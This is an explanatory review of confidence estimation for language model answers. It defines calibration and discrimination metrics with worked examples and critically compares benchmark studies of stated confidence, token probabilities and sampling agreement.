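# Calibrated confidence as a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct, compared with retrieval scores and internal representations

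## How confidence is measured and how a predictor of correctness is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It usually answers factual questions fluently, whether or not the answer is right. Confidence estimation tries to give each answer a number that predicts whether it is right. Researchers get that number from what the model writes about its own certainty, the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, a search of outside text, or the activations inside the network. With a reliable number, a user can decide which answers to check, and a developer can decide when a system should look something up or pass the question to a person.

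Each item consists of a question, one model's answer to it, and a label, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A predictor of correctness takes the question, and often the answer too, and returns a score. Papers in this area also predict other outcomes, such as whether the model declines to answer (abstention), whether its repeated answers agree, or whether a retrieved passage would help it. A signal that predicts one of these outcomes well can predict another badly. This matters when interpreting *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which uses its signals mostly to predict abstention rather than error.

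### Where the labels come from

One question from that study will serve for all the definitions: "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" It comes from SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues turned the set into multiple choice, here with the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Sugeno is the right answer. (His first name is very likely Michio, and "Michael" a slip in the options.)

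The slip shows what can go wrong with exact match, the easiest way to label answers. Exact match compares the model's answer with a stored string, so a model that wrote "Michio Sugeno" would get a 0 against this key, and a model that wrote just "Sugeno" would get a 0 even against a corrected one. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) uses exact match for simplicity and gives no partial credit for overlapping words. Exact match usually errs by marking right answers wrong, which makes a confident model look more overconfident than it is.

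Multiple choice avoids the problem of grading differently worded answers, but it lets a model be right by luck. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model with no idea who won an award can still rule out an option that isn't a person, such as Golden Gate, which raises its chance to a third. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) used only multiple choice and answers copied from a passage because they found free-form answers, which can be correct paraphrases, too hard to grade.

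The usual way around this is to use a grading model, a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, then judges whether the candidate answer is correct. It would probably accept "Michio Sugeno". Grading models also make mistakes, and Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that automated labels can be noisy when a question is ambiguous or its answer changes with time.

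Some replies do not answer the question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a prompt that has the grader sort replies into "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable" without attempting the question itself. A study that labels replies only as correct or incorrect needs a rule for the last two categories. If it counts "I don't know" as incorrect, a score that only detects refusals will look like a good predictor of error.

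### The signals on one question

Suppose the model answers Sugeno.

**Stated confidence** is a number or phrase the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and prompted it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). A model that picks "Highly likely" has a stated confidence of 0.85, the midpoint of that class. Other prompts ask for a whole number between 0 and 100. Models can also be prompted for their confidence before they try the question, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) scores this separately from confidence given after solving. Only the later rating can take the model's specific answer into account.

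**Token-probability confidence** is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. In the multiple-choice format the answer is a single digit, so if the model answers "2", its confidence is the probability of "2" divided by the total probability of "1" to "4". For free text, Jiang and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, each conditional on the ones before. If the four tokens of "Michio Sugeno" had probabilities 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the product would be 0.51. Longer answers get smaller products simply because they have more tokens. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a common correction, which is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the geometric mean is 0.84.

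A subtler problem is that a model can give a correct answer a low probability because it favours another wording with a similar meaning. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Addison had practised for months for a driving exam, and the right description was "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04 and gave "dedicated" 0.94. The model assigns its probability to a specific string of text, but a predictor of correctness must estimate whether the meaning of that string is true. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration.

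**P(True)** partly avoids this problem. The researcher gives the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and records the probability of the token "True". If "True" gets 0.66 and "False" gets 0.22, the normalised value is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. This is the probability that the model judges the answer true, rather than the probability that it generates the answer. It is not stated confidence, because the model doesn't write a number.

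**Sampling agreement** is the share of repeated answers that say the same thing. If a model is asked a question twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and fourteen answers name Sugeno, the agreement is 0.7. Word overlap is a poor test of whether two answers match, because "Michio Sugeno" and "Sugeno" share only half their words. Researchers therefore often use a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. A model that gives the same wrong name all twenty times has perfect agreement. Kumaran and colleagues also compute a similar-looking difficulty score from twenty runs of GPT-4o, but it is the share of runs that were *correct*, so it requires the answer key.

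**A retrieval score** measures how closely a question matches text found in an outside collection. Kumaran and colleagues searched Wikipedia for each question and took the first 500 characters of summary text from up to three articles. A small separate encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) then turned the question and each text into vectors of 384 numbers. The score is the highest cosine similarity between the question's vector and any text's vector, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. A high score for the Rosenblatt question would mean that Wikipedia has text on a similar subject, but not necessarily that the text includes the 2010 winner's name or that the model can give it. When the search found nothing, the question got a score of 0, which is higher than the scores of some retrieved texts, which went as low as −0.165.

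**A question embedding** is the vector for the question itself, from the same kind of separate encoder. To turn it into a score, a researcher trains a classifier on questions with known labels. The classifier might learn that the language model does badly on questions about minor engineering prizes. Kumaran and colleagues reduced the embedding's 384 numbers to ten principal components, the directions along which the questions vary most, and these kept 23 percent of the variance.

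A **hidden state** is also a vector, but it holds the answering model's activations at a given layer and token, for example at the colon after "Answer" just before the model commits to an option. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on such vectors. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If two models answer the Rosenblatt question, the question embedding is the same for both because neither model produced it, but their hidden states differ and may carry different information about whether each model can recall the name. The terms used in papers can obscure this difference. Zhang and colleagues use "input example embedding" for an average of final-layer hidden states from the answering model, which is why they contrast it with sentence embeddings.

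| Signal | When it is available | Access to the answering model | Needs right/wrong labels to yield a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | before or after the answer, depending on the prompt | text only | no |
| Token-probability confidence | with the answer | token probabilities | no |
| P(True) | after the answer | token probabilities | no |
| Sampling agreement | after several answers | text only | no |
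| Retrieval score | before the answer | none | no |
| Question embedding | before the answer | none | yes |
| Hidden state with a probe | before or after, depending on the token | weights, or some other route to the activations | yes |

Shorinwa and colleagues class token-probability methods as "white-box", but these methods can work without access to the model's weights. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, used the log-probabilities that GPT-4o's interface returns. A probe does need the model's activations, which in practice restricts outside researchers to open models. A correctness model is any system trained or prompted to predict whether a given model's answer is right, including a classifier on question embeddings or a probe on hidden states.

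### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that the score's values match the share of correct answers at each value. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

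Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Sort the *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on the bins, since overconfidence and underconfidence inside one wide bin cancel out.

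The Brier score dispenses with bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer *i* and $o_i$ for its label,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that if an answer has probability *p* of being right, reporting exactly *p* gives the lowest expected score. Some training methods include it in their reward for this reason. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property, and a predictor can bring it to zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

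AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,o_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,o_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC values may not be comparable across papers, because Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as the area under a plot of risk (the error rate) against coverage (the share of questions answered), which is different from the ROC curve.

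### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Signal B gives 0.95 to six answers, five of them correct, and 0.75 to the other four, one of them correct.

Signal A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, and 60 percent of the answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But it can't identify which answers are correct. Every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

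Signal B is badly overconfident. Its upper group has an accuracy of 5/6, or 0.83, at a confidence of 0.95, and its lower group has an accuracy of 0.25 at a confidence of 0.75. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.117 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.27. The AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 15 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 1, and the other 8 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 4)/24 = 0.79. Accepting only the answers marked 0.95 would raise accuracy from 0.6 to 0.83.

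Replacing 0.95 and 0.75 with the accuracies observed in the two groups, 0.83 and 0.25, lowers the ECE to 0 but doesn't change the AUROC.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal B | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.108 | 0.082 |
| Signal B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.082 |

Good calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a signal to be useful. Choosing by Brier score alone would have been a mistake here, since the constant 0.6 scores slightly better than the raw Signal B. In published comparisons, too, the best method can depend on the metric. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports that on SimpleQA a rival method had the lower ECE and its own method had the higher AUROC.

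The last two columns explain the Brier figures. Group the answers by their confidence value, and write $c_k$ for the confidence in group *k*, $a_k$ for its accuracy, $n_k$ for its size and $a$ for the accuracy overall. The average squared error inside a group is $(c_k-a_k)^2+a_k(1-a_k)$. Averaging over the groups and rearranging gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

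Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, despite its name, and lower is better. Resolution is credit for sorting the answers into groups whose accuracies really differ. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both signals. Signal B loses 0.108 to miscalibration and earns 0.082 for sorting, and recalibration cancels the loss without touching the credit. (The split is exact when every group holds a single confidence value; bins that mix values leave a small remainder.)

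The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores misleading to compare across datasets. On questions where a model is right 5 percent of the time, a constant confidence of 0.05 scores 0.0475, far better than anything in the table, even though it can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

With only ten answers, one wrong label changes these numbers a lot. If exact match had marked one of the five correct answers in the 0.95 group wrong because of its spelling, Signal B's AUROC would have been 0.70 instead of 0.79, and its ECE would have been 0.37.

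### Rescaling a score

Recalibrating Signal B on the same ten answers used to score it was not a fair test, because it guarantees an ECE of 0. A fair test fits the correction on held-out questions with known labels and then applies it to new questions. The corrected scores are called calibrated confidence. Guo and colleagues state that this method assumes the held-out and new questions come from the same distribution.

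The most popular correction is temperature scaling. Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option. Temperature scaling divides all of them by one number *T* before turning them into probabilities, and takes the largest as the confidence:

$$q=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities, and confidence approaches one over the number of options as *T* grows. A *T* close to 0 pushes confidence toward 1. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's choice and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues pick the *T* that makes the correct labels of the held-out set most probable, whereas Kumaran and colleagues pick the one that minimises ECE on 1,000 held-out questions. Mattei and Loureiro show that log-probabilities work as well as logits, which helps when a provider doesn't return logits. They also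 warn that if the model makes no mistakes on a small held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence becomes 1.

Stated confidence doesn't come with logits, so researchers fit a curve directly to the stated number. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses it for the token probabilities of free-form answers and uses temperature scaling for answer options. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Kumaran and colleagues apply it to stated confidence as a check on their main analysis, which uses the raw values.

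None of this improves a ranking much. AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher score, and a strictly increasing function of the score leaves every such comparison as it was. Signal B's 0.95 became 0.83 and its 0.75 became 0.25, and the larger number was still the larger. (A staircase can shift AUROC a little, because a flat step turns two different scores into a tie.)

Temperature scaling can change AUROC when questions have more than two options. Kumaran and colleagues write that AUROC is invariant to it, which is true with two options because the confidence then depends only on the gap between two logits. With four options, the confidence depends on all four logits, and changing the temperature *T* can reverse how two questions rank by confidence. For example, suppose one question has logits (2, 0, 0, 0) and another has (2.1, 1.9, −10, −10). At *T* = 1, their confidences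 are 0.71 and 0.55. At *T* = 4.1, the temperature Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, they are 0.35 and 0.49, although the order of the options within each question is unchanged. How often such reversals happen on real questions has to be measured, so a careful comparison would compute AUROC before and after scaling.

A predictor can also get a high AUROC without using the answers. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, gave every question a random difficulty, and scored a predictor that returned the question's true success rate and ignored the answers. It got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Within-question AUROC, which compares only correct and wrong answers to the same question, would give this predictor exactly 0.5. The retrieval score and any classifier on a question embedding would also get 0.5,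 because their outputs are the same whether the model says Sugeno or Tanaka.

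## Benchmark surveys of stated confidence and token probability

On most question-answering benchmarks, language models are more confident in the answers they get right than in the ones they get wrong. In recent surveys, stated confidence usually has an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 for capable models and close to 0.5 for the smallest ones. A model's average stated confidence is a much weaker guide to its accuracy. Many models seem to state about 90 percent on average, whether they get one question in seven right or six in seven. All the surveys below test how well confidence predicts whether an answer is correct.

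### How the early findings have held up

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 matched the models' accuracy, and found that they clearly did not. Fine-tuning, temperature scaling and rewording the questions and answers all improved the match.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). When the prompt listed the answer options with letters, the probabilities the models assigned to the letters were close to the observed accuracy, and larger models were better calibrated. The result depended on the format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. For open-ended questions, they introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. P(True) improved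 when the prompt also showed the model several of its other sampled answers.

They also found that a model tuned with human feedback was badly overconfident on multiple choice, but that a temperature of 2.5 corrected most of the overconfidence. This suggests that tuning had mainly distorted the scale of the probabilities. Newer results fit that interpretation. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared six Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the instruction and preference tuning that turns a text predictor into a chat model. They write that post-training improved ECE and AUROC for every signal, but in their results table the ECE of token probability got worse in all six pairs. For the 14-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.270 to 0.292, while the AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.700. Stated confidence improved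 on both measures in all six pairs.

The third early finding is that a tuned model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling its answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and others on three sets of questions, and found that stated confidence often had about half the ECE of the sampling estimate. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that Tian and colleagues had no token probabilities, so they estimated an answer's probability from how often it came up in ten samples, which is a form of sampling agreement. People nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability. When Kim and Kang used the same confidence prompt on five open models and computed real token probabilities, the token probabilities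 had the lower average ECE, at 0.31 against 0.43 for stated confidence.

### Eighty models on one benchmark

In the largest survey, Tao and colleagues ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to law. Each model wrote a short explanation, the letter of an option and a confidence from 0 to 100. The survey took three confidence signals from this response. The first was the stated number. The second was the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The third was hedging language, which a separate model measured by reading the response with the number removed and rating how sure the wording sounded.

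The results for stated confidence have a pattern that is easy to miss when reading ECE alone. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy and ECE gives back the average confidence. (If it is underconfident in some bins, the sum is an upper limit.)

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
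|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.148 | 0.767 | 0.915 | 0.504 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.421 | 0.498 | 0.919 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.907 | 0.712 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.119 | 0.901 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.176 | 0.967 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 0.840 | 0.073 | 0.913 | 0.764 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.915 | 0.075 | 0.990 | 0.578 |

Accuracy rises sixfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the sum of accuracy and ECE barely changes. A model's ECE in this survey therefore mostly reflects how often it is wrong. A model that always states about 90 percent confidence becomes well calibrated once it answers about 90 percent of the questions correctly.

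This affects two conclusions that Tao and colleagues draw in the survey. They report that larger models are better calibrated, and that reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, improves calibration without needing higher accuracy. But reasoning mode raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 25 points while its implied average confidence barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913, so the improvement in calibration may come mostly from the higher accuracy. The increase in AUROC from 0.712 to 0.764 is better evidence that reasoning helped, because higher accuracy doesn't by itself raise AUROC.

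They also argue that accuracy and good confidence estimates are separate abilities. As their main example, they describe Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as well calibrated despite a moderate accuracy of 67 percent. But the results table lists its accuracy as 88 percent, among the highest in the study. The lower figure may count unusable replies as wrong. The analysis dropped 17 percent of replies on average because a program could not find an answer or a confidence in them, and reasoning models often ran out of tokens before giving either. If the table is right, the example gives little support for their argument.

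A better-supported conclusion is that a model can do well on calibration and poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. The survey ranks the models by ECE and by AUROC and compares the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tao and colleagues describe the correlation as generally low, and as nearly zero for hedging language. For stated numbers, the individual results show a stronger link than this suggests, mostly because the weakest models do badly on both measures. Gemma-2B and the smallest Qwen3 models have an ECE above 0.5 and an AUROC near 0.5, while most models with an ECE below 0.1 have an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.79. Phi-4-reasoning is a clear exception. It has a low ECE but also a low AUROC, and it seems to state nearly the same high number every time. Among models of similar accuracy, ECE is a poor guide to AUROC. Llama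 3.1 405B and o1-mini both got about 72 percent right, but the Llama model had the lower ECE (0.165 against 0.218) and o1-mini had the higher AUROC (0.776 against 0.712).

Hedging language performed best on average, about 10 percent ahead of the next signal on both ECE and AUROC. I would not trust this result for small models.

For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.495 for stated confidence, 0.486 for token probability and 0.760 for hedging. The hedging result is hard to explain by the model's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the other two measures were close to chance. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the required format, that the judging model gave these replies low scores, and that many of them were wrong. The judging model was also given the question, so it may have lowered the scores of answers it assessed as wrong. The hedging score would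 then partly reflect the judging model's assessment of the answer. Hedging had no advantage for several of the strongest models. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.776 for stated confidence and 0.741 for hedging.

AUROC also varied by subject. For hedging language, it was about 10 percent higher on mathematics, biology, health and physics than on law, philosophy, history and psychology, and the other two signals showed the same pattern. This is discouraging for factual questions, where a model has to recall a fact and can't check it by working it out.

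Long answers may be harder still. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested long-form scientific answers and found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models, which mostly gave the same few high numbers. The paper's correlation weights every non-empty confidence bin equally, however few answers it holds. Because most answers fall in the top bins, a handful in the lower bins can hide a weak relationship or create the appearance of one.

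### Asking more than once

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only the text a model produces. They ran four models on 500 questions from each of four datasets, three of them open-ended, and used GPT-5.1 to grade the open-ended answers. Their results show how stated confidence compares with sampling agreement, but they did not test token probability.

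The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The agreement method is SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether five sampled responses support or contradict the model's answer. The last column comes from asking the model five times for an answer and a confidence, grouping answers with the same meaning, and averaging the confidence in each group.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated once | Sampling agreement | Stated five times |
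|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Agreement among repeated answers predicts correctness far better than a single stated number for the two weaker models, and slightly worse for the two stronger ones. Weak models often guess, and their guesses vary. A strong model makes fewer mistakes on trivia, but it may repeat the same ones each time, and repeated sampling can't expose those. The pattern is less consistent on the other datasets. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, agreement beat a single stated number for all four models.

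Across the three open-ended datasets, asking five times instead of once raised the average AUROC of stated confidence from 0.72 to 0.81 and cut its ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. The results are not perfectly comparable, because the five-sample method picks the answer from the group with the highest average confidence and so sometimes scores a different answer from the single-pass method.

Wang and Zhang also show that some models' confidence responds little to harder questions. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 72 percent on TriviaQA to 35 percent on HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine several facts. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it can't exceed the sum of the two, and for Qwen3-30B that sum fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 89 to 62 percent, but by the same rule its average confidence must also have fallen, from at least 0.84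 to at most 0.74.

Changing the prompt helped the small models more. One method has the model divide 100 percent among several candidate answers and "none of the above". On HotpotQA, this cut the ECE of Qwen3-4B from 0.64 to 0.20, although its accuracy stayed at about a quarter. Having to leave some probability for the alternatives seems to move the model away from its usual 90 percent. This method also had the best AUROC of any single-pass prompt, 0.77, averaged over all the open-ended tests. The worst prompt, at 0.70, relied on hedging language, which had come first in the survey of 80 models. In these tests, a fixed list converted each hedging phrase to a number, without a judging model reading the answer.

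*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found even stronger results for stated confidence in two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. On 99 TriviaQA questions, the confidence stated with the answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. All three samples repeated the model's mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

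These figures are very uncertain because there were so few errors. Each of DeepSeek's mistakes accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so if the model had been confident in one mistake where it was unconfident, its AUROC could have been as much as 0.11 lower. Agreement among three samples can also take only four values, which produces many ties. Meyer and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959 for a third signal, which they call P(True), but this is stated confidence because the model wrote the probability in a second call.

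Their check of the labels may be the most useful part of the study. Exact match had marked four correct DeepSeek answers and three correct Sonnet answers as wrong, including "Hazell" where the key said "James Hazell". After they corrected these labels and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86 to 91 percent for DeepSeek and from 88 to 92 percent for Sonnet. DeepSeek made only nine real errors, so the four false ones were a large share of the answers marked wrong. But they inspected only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that exact match had accepted stayed labeled as correct.

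### Figures for frontier systems

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, and its leaderboard has published calibration error alongside accuracy since the start. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), this is a root-mean-square error based on the model's stated confidence. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. When the benchmark came out, every model tested had accuracy below 10 percent and calibration error above 80 percent.

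The errors have since fallen. The figures below come from Scale AI (18 February 2026), as reproduced in a mirror of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, and from two later studies.

| Date | System | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | HLE | 45.9% | calibration error 50% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | HLE | 34.4% | calibration error 46% |
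| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | HLE | 31.6% | calibration error 49% |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | HLE | 24.4% | calibration error 67% |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ConfidenceBench | 82.7% | Brier 0.103 |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 from TriviaQA | 91.9% | ECE 0.048 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek Flash | 99 from TriviaQA | 90.9% | ECE 0.029 |

Newer models have passed the February accuracies. Artificial Analysis lists *Humanity's Last Exam* scores of 55.5 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.

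Some of the improvement on HLE comes from higher accuracy, as on MMLU-Pro, but models with similar accuracy also differ. On the leaderboard that Scale AI last updated in August 2025, two models with accuracies of 21.6 and 20.3 percent had calibration errors of 72 and 34 percent. The second must have stated much lower confidence on average.

HLE probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which removed many that those models would have answered confidently and correctly. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse in July 2025 also suggested that about 30 percent of HLE's own answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

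ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, kept their 200 multiple-choice questions private, so that models could not have trained on them. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact position of words in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25 percent. That Claude Opus 4.6 could lead here and still have a calibration error of 46 percent on HLE shows how much such figures depend on the questions.

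ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. But its Brier score matches Claude's to three decimals, and a Brier score also rewards accuracy. Their human volunteer is a more interesting comparison. The volunteer got 70.5 percent of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini's. Someone with that accuracy who gave every answer a confidence of 0.705 would score 0.208, so the volunteer's changing confidence removed about half of the error. For Gemini, the constant score is 0.143, and its confidence removed only 28 percent. The volunteer was one person with a minute per question and access to the internet, and could probably tell which searches had succeeded.

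### Why comparisons reach opposite conclusions

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better than token probability. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token probability worked better on less common questions, and Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that sampling agreement worked better than stated confidence. These studies used different models and questions, but Kim and Kang show that which measure works better can change even when the model, questions, answers and stated numbers stay the same.

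Kim and Kang tested five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, for 20 combinations in all. Each model gave its best guess and a probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the label fixed, and computed the token probability of the same answer after different prompts. These included a bare prompt, with just the question and the word "Answer:", and the original prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

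| Signal, averaged over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare prompt | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks answers much better than token probability does with the bare prompt, but worse with the original prompt. The average token probability of the answers also rose from 0.149 to 0.732, while the average ECE hardly changed, because these probabilities went from mostly too low to too high.

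The reason is probably that a chat model given a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence. A model that can correctly name the winner of the Rosenblatt award may still give "Michio" a low probability as the first word, because its reply would start with "The". Kim and Kang's other tests support this explanation. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess removed stated confidence's lead in AUROC. In a multiple-choice format, where the prompt already asked for just a letter, the measure with the best AUROC never changed.

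The choice of metric can also determine which signal looks better. With the bare prompt, token probability has a better ECE but a worse AUROC than stated confidence. ECE also depends on how hard the questions are. Token probabilities after the original prompt were too high, so they looked better calibrated on benchmarks where the models did well. Token probability had a lower ECE after the original prompt than after the bare one in eight out of ten combinations with accuracy above 50 percent, and in none with accuracy below 50 percent. A stricter grading rule has a similar effect. Switching to exact match changed the ECE gap between the two signals by 0.181 with the bare prompt and by 0.005 with the original one.

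Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve published comparisons and found that they used "probability" for different things, including the probability of a single "True" token, the average over an answer, and the share of samples that agreed. The survey of 80 models averaged token probability over the whole response, so its score partly reflects how predictable the wording of the explanation was. In that survey, token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for six of the eight Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, but for only two without it.

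Kim and Kang recommend that a system scoring its own answers compute token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, which is also the prompt under which token probability ranked answers best. Their main tests cover short answers from fairly small open models that did not reason first, and they found the same shift in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. Prompts also affect stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for a probability, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 percent of answers.

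### What one answer per question leaves open

Nearly all the AUROCs above compare answers to different questions, so a model could score well by being less confident about law than about biology, even if its confidence didn't indicate whether a particular answer was right. Xia and colleagues' simulated predictor reached an AUROC of 0.83 this way, higher than almost every figure for stated confidence in the survey of 80 models.

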